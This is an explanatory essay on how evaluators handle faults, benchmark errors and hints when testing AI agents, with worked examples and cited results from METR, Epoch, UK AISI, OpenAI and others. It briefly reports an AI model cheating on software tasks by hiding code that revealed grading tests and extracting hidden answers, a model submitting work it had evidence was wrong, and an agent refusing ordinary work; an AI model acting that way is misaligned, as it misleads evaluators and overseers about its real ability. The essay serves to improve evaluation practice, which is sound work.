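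The results in schools are mixed. In a Texas experiment, researchers randomly assigned third-graders to take a state reading test either in the standard way or with accommodations. Pupils given accommodations took the test in two sessions and heard the proper nouns and the wording of the questions read aloud. The accommodations, which targeted a well-defined difficulty, helped only pupils with dyslexia who had trouble decoding words, raising their odds of passing sevenfold.

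The results for extra time are less clear. In one comparison of two time conditions, the change in performance did not differ significantly between pupils with and without disabilities. A review of 40 studies of accommodations reached no consistent conclusion, partly because the accommodations and the pupils varied so much. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to extra time is a bigger budget.

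Evaluators of agents have one big advantage over researchers in schools. Nobody can assign a disability to a pupil at random, but an evaluator can crash a browser at random. They can therefore measure each kind of help with and without the fault. The success rates below are invented, for a short version of the library task:

| Condition | No help | Browser restart | Message naming the annual reports |
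|---|---|---|---|
| Browser works | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Evaluator has crashed the browser | 10% | 59% | 10% |

The restart brings crashed runs back to the level of undisturbed ones and has no effect on the rest. The message doesn't help an agent without a browser, but it gives a large advantage to an agent that had no system fault. If a supposed repair had raised the crashed runs to 75%, well above the undisturbed ones, the evaluators would have reason to suspect that it also helped the agent with the task.

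Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how memory and processing limits affected results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit, with the same Claude model and harness. Under the strict limit, the system killed a container as soon as it went over its allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With a limit three times as high, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

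Between the threefold limit and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Runs saved from crashing could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the extra resources probably also helped runs that weren't crashing. Anthropic reports that agents could now try approaches such as installing large software packages. Adding memory up to about three times the recommended amount therefore mostly fixed a system fault, while adding more increasingly helped the agent do the task.

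The experiment needs many runs. With a success rate of around 60% and 50 runs in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points. Even with 400 runs in each group, an advantage of five points could go unnoticed. Nobody can run a 48-hour task that many times when each attempt costs thousands of dollars, so evaluators would have to test the fix on shorter tasks and assume it works the same on long ones. The tasks also can't be too easy. If undisturbed agents already pass 98% of the time, even a complete solution could raise their score by only two points.

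A more serious problem is that some hints would pass this test. Telling an agent that the task is about visits, not loans, helps a great deal if it has misread the task and almost not at all if it has understood it. If evaluators treat the misreading as the "fault", the hint looks like a repair, because it helps only the runs that needed it. Letting pupils use a calculator in an arithmetic test might likewise help only those who can't do the sums. A rise in the scores of undisturbed runs is therefore good evidence that a change contains help, but the absence of a rise doesn't make the change a repair. Evaluators still have to ask whether the obstacle was part of what the evaluation was meant to measure.

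### Eight incidents from one run

Suppose that one agent meets eight obstacles during the 48-hour library task. The table classifies them by METR's guidelines.

| Incident | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The browser crashes | Spurious | It is an infrastructure bug, and a restart would help on any task |
| An archive's website shows a CAPTCHA | Spurious | The site blocks bots but let the human researchers through |
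| The harness cuts off the end of the instructions, which asks for a source for every figure | Spurious | It is a bug in the agent's software |
| The agent refuses to copy figures from a report because the report names library staff | Spurious | A little training would probably remove the refusal |
| The agent opens an account with an archive, then omits the password when it summarises its notes | Tradeoff | Longer notes would keep the password but leave less room for other work |
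| The agent searches a national database nine times for figures that it doesn't contain | Tradeoff | Giving up sooner would help here but hurt on tasks that reward persistence |
| One library's table appears blank in the browsing tool | Tradeoff | Code written for this page would overfit |
| The agent doesn't know that two libraries merged in 2011 and keeps looking for separate figures | Real | The fact is useful only for this task |

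Operators could reasonably disagree about several of these cases, even the crash, which looks like the clearest. If the agent had opened 400 pages at once and used up the computer's memory, one operator might blame the computer and another the agent. Anthropic saw something like this on a statistics task in Terminal-Bench. Some models began by installing many software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others did the mathematics with what was already installed. Under a tight memory limit, the crash was partly a result of the model's choice.

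How to treat the refusal depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone estimating what a thief could do with the model would want to remove it, as METR does. A city archivist deciding which agent to buy would count it as a failure, since the product on sale will refuse in the same way.

The forgotten password is the hardest of the eight cases to classify. METR's lists support two answers, because they class an overly short summary as a tradeoff but trouble using earlier information as a real failure. If the harness had deleted the note by itself, that would be a bug. Resetting the password would give the agent no information about library visits, and a technician who knew nothing about libraries could do it on any website. But much of the difficulty of a two-day task is keeping track of one's own work. The group defined its construct as research "with a working browser and computer", which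 doesn't settle whether the agent must also look after its own notes.

The repeated search could also be a spurious failure. METR counts fixations as spurious if the same unhelpful action keeps recurring, so an operator would have to check whether this agent gets stuck in the same way on other tasks. Even if it does, telling the agent to leave this database would be a hint, because that rules out a source. A rule in every prompt, such as "after three failed searches, try somewhere else", would be a general fix.

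Operators can limit how much their own preferences affect such decisions. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters for subjective judgments, ideally people who don't know what result the researchers expect. For the library task, two people could independently classify each incident, using logs with the agent's name removed. For safety tests, where a developer may prefer a low score, METR adds that researchers must not lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat.

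If the raters still disagree, the group can calculate the score both ways and see whether its conclusion changes. METR did this with the seven problematic tasks, and its assessment of the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the same with and without them.

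## Repairing a fault: resume, rerun or rescore

Once operators have confirmed that a system fault spoiled a run, they can fix the fault and restart the task, patch it and let the agent continue, count the run as a success, exclude it from the score, or count it as a failure. For spurious failures on the final test, METR's 2024 guidelines let evaluators rerun the task, patch the run or count it as a success. Evaluators also commonly exclude faulted runs or count them as failures, partly because evaluation software makes both easy. The same set of runs can give very different scores depending on the choice.

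### Five ways to handle a faulted run

Fixing the fault and rerunning the task usually comes closest to showing what the agent would have done on a working system. It also takes the most time and compute, and it discards everything the agent did before the fault, good or bad. For example, an agent that had spent 30 hours collecting loan figures instead of visits gets a second chance to read the task properly.

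The operators need to remove the cause of the fault before they rerun the task. Suppose a browser crashes at random, once every 24 hours on average, and every crash ends the run. An attempt that needs 12 hours will finish about 61% of the time, and one that needs 48 hours about 14% of the time. If the operators repeat the task without fixing the crashes until an attempt finishes, they will mostly collect quick attempts, including those in which the agent gave up early.

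Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) software for running evaluations, can repeat failed attempts automatically. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get "re-rolled" more often and could have a higher chance of success. It advises checking afterwards whether the repeated attempts have significantly different results from the rest. This comparison is fair only between attempts at similar tasks, because long tasks may be both harder and more likely to crash.

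Some faults persist however many times the operators retry. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, encountered this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, whenever the connection to the model failed, Epoch retried the problem at least ten times and marked it wrong if every retry failed. Epoch marked 3 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier wrong for this reason, and Gemini scored 19% on that tier. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

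Fixing the fault and resuming preserves the agent's existing attempt, including its mistakes. For a 48-hour task, it may be the only affordable choice. If only the browser has crashed, restarting it is enough, but if the whole computer goes down, the operators need a saved copy of the run. Inspect can save one at regular intervals, by default every 500,000 tokens. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that a resumed run recovers its messages, the files in chosen folders and its count of time and tokens used, and that downtime doesn't count towards the time limit. The run loses running programs, open connections and anything held only in memory. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* describes a similar feature on METR's platform, which is off by default and which most current agents don't support.

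Resuming can bias the result in either direction. If a long calculation was running, the agent has to notice that it stopped and start it again, which an undisturbed agent never has to do. But the agent also gets to repeat whatever it did after the last save, and may do it better. Operators sometimes extend a deadline, as they did in a research study by CRUX, a project that runs open-world evaluations. An extension is a repair only to the extent that it restores time lost to a fault.

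Counting the run as a success makes sense if the fault occurred after the agent had finished, for example if the table of library visits was complete and correct but the upload failed. If the fault occurred earlier, the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. That may be tolerable in a test for dangerous capabilities, where an overestimate is usually the safer mistake, but it would give someone choosing between two products an inflated score.

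Operators who exclude a faulted run remove it from both the passes and the total. Inspect does this by default when operators let an evaluation continue despite errors. The effect is small when faults are rare. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has allowed up to 2% of the problems in an evaluation to fail in this way, because that is usually well within the statistical uncertainty of the score. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure. The missing 23 problems leave 4.6 percentage points of the full score unknown.

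When Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a hosting service with a very high error rate, it drew 100 problems at random and retried each one until it completed. This was a better way to exclude problems because the choice did not depend on where errors occurred, although the smaller sample made the score less precise.

Counting the run as a failure suits a test of unattended use, because crashes affect the customer too. Epoch did this on purpose when it compared companies that host open models, to measure how much the choice of host affected the results. It normally clears all errors before publishing a model's score. But in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 kept running into timeouts and network errors, and Epoch was short of time. It sent eight of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems straight to grading, which generally meant a mark of zero. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also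 solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, 50 short and 50 long. When the system has no faults, the agent passes 90% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones on average, so its expected score is 65% (45 short tasks and 20 long ones).

Faults affected one short run (2%) and 15 long runs (30%). If we assume for now that faults occur regardless of how well the agent is doing, it passes on average 44.1 of the 49 unaffected short runs (90%) and 14 of the 35 unaffected long runs (40%).

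| What the operators do with the 16 faulted runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault and rerun them | (45 + 20) / 100 | 65% |
| Count them as failures | (44.1 + 14) / 100 | 58.1% |
| Exclude them | (44.1 + 14) / (49 + 35) | 69.2% |
| Count them as successes | (44.1 + 14 + 16) / 100 | 74.1% |

Patching and continuing would also give 65%, provided that the agent lost nothing and gained nothing from the interruption.

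Counting every faulted run as a failure makes the score too low, and counting every one as a success makes it too high. Excluding faulted runs also skews the score, but this is easier to miss because leaving out spoiled data sounds neutral. Long runs have more time to hit a fault. In this example the long tasks are also harder, so exclusion removes 15 hard tasks and only one easy one. This reduces the share of long tasks from half of the original test to 42% of the remaining runs.

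This can even reverse a comparison. A second agent with the same ability that met no faults would score 65%, four points below the agent whose runs kept crashing.

The operators can correct the error by calculating the pass rate for each group of tasks and giving each group its original weight. Among undisturbed runs, the pass rate is 44.1/49, or 90%, for short runs and 14/35, or 40%, for long runs. Each group made up half of the test, so the corrected score is (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%.

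The correction assumes that, within each group, faults are equally likely to hit good and bad attempts. Suppose all 15 of the faulted long runs would have failed anyway, perhaps because a struggling agent opens too many pages and runs out of memory. The 35 undisturbed runs then contain all 20 passes, so their pass rate is 57% and the corrected score is 73.6%, almost nine points too high. Counting faults as failures would give 64.1%, which is nearly right in this case. Most of Anthropic's crashed runs on Terminal-Bench were of this kind.

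Operators who don't know which assumption holds can publish two scores, one counting every faulted run as a failure and the other counting every faulted run as a success. If the other runs are sound, the score that set of attempts would have received without faults must lie between the two. The gap between them equals the share of runs that met a fault, here 16 points. If one agent's lower score is above another agent's higher score, the treatment of faults can't have decided which one came out ahead.

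### Who gets another attempt

Labelling mistakes can distort the score as much as using the wrong repair method. Suppose the operators rerun all 16 faulted runs and get a score of 65%. They then look through the 30 long tasks that the agent failed, wrongly decide that ten of those failures were system faults, and rerun those too. Each new attempt has a 40% chance of passing, so on average the agent gains four passes and its score rises to 69%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

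The real gain might be smaller, because the tasks an agent fails tend to be the harder ones in their group. It could also be much larger if the operators kept finding new "faults" until all ten attempts passed. The gain comes from repeating only failed runs. If the operators had repeated ten long runs chosen at random, they would have expected four passes before and four after. So when a fault has affected a batch of runs without ending them, operators should rerun the whole batch, including the runs that passed.

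METR warns researchers not to introduce the opposite bias by using exclusions or reruns to lower a score. It treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence that someone has gamed the evaluation. A drop is suspicious because, as the worked example shows, a spurious failure already counts against the agent, so repairing it should raise the score or leave it unchanged.

Sometimes a bug lets an agent pass a task when it shouldn't, and METR allows reruns in these cases under stricter rules. It says evaluators should alter and rerun the task only if a clear bug makes it differ from its written specification, or if people who try it again now find it significantly easier than the original human testers did. Without such a rule, a developer could keep dismissing worrying successes as spurious. A company that wants to advertise its model has the opposite motive, so its reruns of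 failures need more scrutiny than its reruns of successes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three treatments, three results

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had to decide how to count disputed runs on its software tasks. These runs involved cheating by the model, not help from an operator. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

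As given earlier, the time horizon is 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and over 270 hours, at least 24 times as long, if they count as successes. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts instead, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The last interval is so wide because discarding the disputed attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Weighting by task group, as in the worked example, can't fix this, since a group with no remaining runs has no pass rate to weight. Rerunning the tasks might not have helped either, if the model had cheated again. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so rewording them might yield usable runs, but it would also change the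 test.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The disputed runs made the time horizon too uncertain to show whether the model was significantly beyond the state of the art. METR concluded that it was not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### When the benchmark is at fault

A mistake in a task affects every run of that task, whereas a crash affects only one. If only the grading was wrong, evaluators can regrade the agents' existing work. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how Inspect can score a saved log without running the model again. If the task itself was wrong, the agents were working on the wrong problem and have to try again. They also need a rerun if a faulty grader gave them feedback while they worked, because they may have changed a correct answer in response.

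In January 2026, Epoch had to rescore one FrontierMath problem and rerun another, both from the hardest tier. The first had a fault in its grading program, so Epoch regraded the old answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other had a fault in its problem statement, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

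Faults on a much larger scale came to light over the following months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. Some had tests that checked for features the task description never mentioned. Others had tests that required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so many valid solutions failed.

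OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones.

A broken task can favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that only knows how to program. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the information in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

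In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers working separately classed 249 as broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had not flagged.

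Not all of these faults lower scores. The engineers found that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may reflect good work, and others a lenient test or a remembered solution.

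FrontierMath needed repairs on a similar scale. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The update of 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

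### Why a repair needs a new version

After a repair, old and new scores don't measure quite the same thing. If ten tasks in a 100-task benchmark have wrong answer keys, correct answers to those tasks fail. A model that can solve 50 of the tasks, including five of those ten, therefore scores 45%. After the evaluators correct the keys, a new model with the same ability scores 50%, so a chart of both scores would wrongly show five points of progress.

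UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns against crediting models with a change that came from the evaluation. UK AISI maintains a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, and its *Task Versioning* sets out when a task needs a new version number. Reasons include bug fixes that affect results and changes to the scoring, data or prompt. Each new version also needs an entry in a public changelog.

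Evaluators can use a version number to warn readers not to compare two scores, but to provide a usable comparison they have to run earlier models on the repaired benchmark. A repair may leave the ranking much as it was, as Buchanan and colleagues found with Terminal-Bench 2.0. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements by the news aggregator backlist, likewise reports higher scores and broadly similar rankings. But evaluators could only learn this by testing several models on the corrected problems, and similar rankings don't make the old scores interchangeable with the new ones.

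Rerunning everything can be expensive, so evaluators take shortcuts. When Epoch increased FrontierMath's token budget tenfold in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Its January correction skipped models that had scored 10% or less. Each could have gained at most one problem out of 48, or about two percentage points. That matters little for deciding which model leads, but more for tracking how fast the weaker models improve.

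If the earlier model is no longer available, evaluators can test the new model on the old version of the benchmark. UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old version. The two scores will be comparable, but the old faults will affect both. If the evaluators have kept the old model's result for each problem, they can also compare the two models on only the problems that the repair didn't change. FrontierMath had 203 such problems after the June update.

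## Giving planned hints and measuring their worth

Most benchmarks forbid hints, but evaluators can give them and still get a usable measurement if they treat help as a condition of the test, like the time limit. To do this, they write the hints before any scored run, give every agent the same hints in the same words and order, and publish a separate score for each amount of help.

In the library task, the mildest hint might be "Reread the task before you record a figure." A stronger one would tell the agent that the task is about visits, not loans, and the strongest would add that the figures are in the annual reports. An agent that needs the strongest hint has done less of the research than one that needs only the mildest, but both would score zero without help.

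Evaluators can start separate runs for each amount of help, or they can use a ladder within one run, giving the next hint whenever the agent meets a fixed trigger. The ladder needs fewer runs because each run can cover several levels. However, an agent that gets its second hint after six hours has six fewer hours to use it, and may already have filled its table with loan figures. Separate runs avoid these problems, but four levels with 50 runs each require 200 runs per task.

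Separate runs can also show that a hint does harm. On a ladder, the run stops once the agent passes, so the share of passes cannot fall from one level to the next, however bad the hint is.

### Guided and unguided runs in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 40 professional-level cybersecurity puzzles from four competitions. To solve a puzzle, the agent must find and submit a secret string called a flag. In unguided mode, it gets only the task. In subtask mode, it answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, with one attempt at each, and the last answer is the flag.

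The researchers calculated three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks that an agent solves without the questions. The guided score is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the questions. The subtask score is the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tasks. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so the run counted as a full success for the guided score and as 80% for the subtask score.

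Each model had one attempt at each task in each mode:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
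| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Three of the eight models scored lower with guidance, but each drop was 2.5 percentage points, or one task, and may be chance. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task with each of four harnesses, and counted the best attempt. The guided score was then at least as high as the unguided one in all eight combinations of model and harness. The largest gain was from 10% to 20%, for GPT-4o with one of the harnesses.

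The two modes also differed in budget. An unguided agent could take 15 steps in total, while a guided agent could take five per question, which allowed ten steps on a task with two questions and 25 on a task with five. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the effect came from the questions and how much from the steps. A third condition with the larger budget but no questions would have separated the two effects.

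Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Without guiding questions, no model solved a task that had taken that team more than 11 minutes. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes, in the test that allowed three attempts. The human teams didn't have the guiding questions, so this result doesn't show that Claude could do two hours of expert work.

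These scores are now dated, and researchers who still use the tasks don't always run them under the same conditions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents that takes cost into account, used 39 of the tasks, allowed three submissions per task and averaged the results of three runs, so its scores can't be compared with those from 2024 to measure progress.

### Hints in OpenAI's cyber range

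A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI introduced its own in April 2025, in the system card (a company's report on how it tested a model) for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI ran each scenario in three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent got a goal and a key for logging in. In the hints condition, it also got a rough plan. In the last condition, it got part of the code needed to solve the scenario.

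OpenAI ran 30 attempts per condition on a scenario set in the network of a small online retailer, and 16 per condition on an easier scenario. No model solved either scenario unaided or with hints, but o3 and o4-mini solved both when they had the code. OpenAI also recorded which milestones each attempt reached, and both models still reached significantly more of them with hints. In July 2025, OpenAI repeated the three conditions with ChatGPT agent and got much the same result.

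In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios with 30 attempts each. It dropped the condition with code because that had made the task too easy. The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, solved no scenarios unaided and occasionally solved two with hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of 30 attempts unaided and never solved the others. With hints, it solved that scenario consistently and three others at least once, including the online retailer, which no model had solved without the code.

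OpenAI concluded that these results did not amount to a significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed so much help. That is a reasonable argument about an agent attacking on its own, but a weaker one about a skilled person using the model, who might be able to write the rough plan.

The unaided and hinted results in the GPT-5 card are hard to compare because OpenAI reported them with different measures. It used pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds, for unaided runs, and pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for hinted runs. By the usual formula, an agent that succeeded in two of 30 unaided attempts would have a pass@12 of about 65% but a pass@1 of only 7%. If hints doubled its successes to four, its hinted score would be 13%, and a careless reader might think the hints did harm. Evaluators should use the same measure at every level of help.

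An agent that seems to need a hint may only need more attempts. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided attempts at the easier scenario in July and solved it once in 30 in August. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of trials. An agent that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row.

Unaided agents have since become much better at tests of this kind. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Because Astra can already solve those nine without help, evaluators could use a hint only to measure how much more often it succeeds. Evaluators can also make the unaided task harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6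 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model gets an objective on a real system but no information about where to look or how to attack.

### Counting help in bits

A ladder puts hints in order but doesn't measure how much more help each one gives than the last. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured help in "expert bits", the amount of information a human expert has to supply for the agent to complete the task.

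A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit of information, and a choice among eight conveys three, because log₂ 8 = 3. So if an agent proposes eight possible actions and an expert picks one, the choice conveys at most 3 bits, and less if it is predictable. For example, if the expert takes the agent's top suggestion seven times out of eight, and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, each choice conveys about 0.9 bits on average.

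Supplying a step to a particular agent is worth −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the agent would have taken the step unaided. A step that the agent always takes is worth 0 bits, one that it takes half the time is worth 1 bit, and one that it takes a quarter of the time is worth 2 bits.

This agrees with the count for eight proposals. An agent that is right a quarter of the time will make two correct proposals out of eight on average. The expert only has to steer it to either one, which takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

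The bits for successive steps add up:

B = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

The product in brackets is the agent's chance of taking every step unaided, which equals 2 to the power of −B. For five steps with p = 1/4 each, B is 5 × 2 = 10 bits, and the chance of taking all five unaided is (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰.

This lets evaluators estimate success rates too low to observe directly. If an agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, they would need about 3,070 complete runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Instead, they could start the agent at each of the five steps and watch 40 short attempts at each, or 200 in all. The estimate would be rough, since chance alone could put it anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,400.

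The calculation also assumes that each probability describes an agent that has completed the earlier steps and is in the same position as if it had done so without help. This may not hold, because an agent that worked out a step may understand something that an agent given the answer doesn't.

The task must also have only one route to the solution. If the agent had another route with the same small chance of success, its total chance would nearly double, and it would actually need about 9 bits of help.

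Retries can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the agent can try each step three times and can tell when it has succeeded. Its chance at each step rises from 25% to 58%, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 1 in 15. The difficulty falls from 10 bits to about 4. A calculation that allows one try per step would therefore greatly understate the agent's ability on a long task where it can check its own work.

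The worth of a step that the agent never takes can't be measured exactly. If the agent fails to take the step in all 40 attempts, its probability p of taking it could still be as high as about 7%, so the step is worth at least 3.8 bits. But p could also be zero, and then no number of bits would be enough.

Even when the calculation is right, bits can be a poor guide to how useful the help was. Suppose the agent in the library task loses the password to an archive, eight characters chosen at random from 64 symbols. Supplying it is worth 48 bits because the agent has almost no chance of guessing it, yet the password has nothing to do with research ability. If the agent correctly reads the task as being about visits in half of all unaided runs, telling it so is worth only 1 bit, even though the whole table is wrong in the other half without that help.

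The number of bits in a hint also doesn't show who could have supplied it. A 2-bit hint might come from anyone who has read the task sheet, or only from a specialist after a week's work. In a safety evaluation this may matter more than the number of bits, because it affects how many attackers could give an agent the same help.

An agent may also fail to use a hint. In OpenAI's first cyber range test, some older models still struggled with the online retailer even with the solution code, which OpenAI says they did not always read properly. The code contained much more information than the rough plan, but it helped those models little. So evaluators have to measure a hint's value by running the agent with and without it, rather than judging by its length or content.

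### When the agent decides whether to ask

Evaluators can also let the agent decide when to ask for help. The evaluation then measures whether the agent notices that something is missing, as well as whether it can do the task.

Models differ greatly in how readily they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none.

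In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and added three to five "blockers" to each. A blocker is a piece of information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

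The agent isn't supposed to be able to guess the answers. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with every gap filled. The agent can also discover most of the gaps only by working on the task. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers when it could read the task but not explore the database, and 61% when it could do both.

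The score for asking, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. The score discourages agents from asking about everything. For example, an agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

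The main results compare runs in which the agent had all the information from the start with runs in which it had to ask. The percentages show how often at least one of three attempts passed:

| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Programming, all information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
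| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.5 scores highest on a longer list of ten models, with 29% across both kinds of task. All ten are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the current gap may be smaller.

The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although each task contains about four blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave up even though it could ask. In 8 of the 20 database failures that the researchers attributed to a wrong goal or invented information, it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong.

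Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask, rather than the ability to do the tasks. The gap is large, so this is probably most of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Agents with full information got the answers before they started, while agents that asked got them partway through, perhaps after building on a wrong assumption. Giving an agent every answer halfway through, without its having to ask, would show how much the delay matters. The pass rate is also strict, because an agent that resolves three of four blockers fails, as does one that never asks.

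A model can be trained to ask better questions. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions, and it got better at asking them and at passing tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on a test where help is available without making the model any better at working alone.

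### How a simulated helper can leak answers

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks usually needs a language model to play the helper, and that model has to know the answers. If it can reply freely, it may give away more than the agent asked for. For example, if an agent asks how quick a pit stop has to be, the helper might give the time limit and also name the database column to use. The agent would then get credit for solving a problem it never noticed.

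A helper can also leak information by confirming guesses. The agent can ask whether the limit is 20 seconds, then 25, then 30, until the helper says yes. Even a refusal can leak information. If the helper replies, "I can't tell you which of the two tables is correct," the agent learns that there are two tables and that the choice matters.

Trinh and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the helper to prewritten replies. A fixed language model compares each question with a stored list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the stored answer for that blocker. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets at most one answer, and a very broad question gets none.

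The researchers checked the language model's decisions against human labels and found a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%. Only about 3% of the questions it accepted should not have been answered, but it rejected about 9% of the valid ones. An agent that gets the reply "irrelevant question" to a good question may stop asking, and its failure would then be partly due to a fault in the harness.

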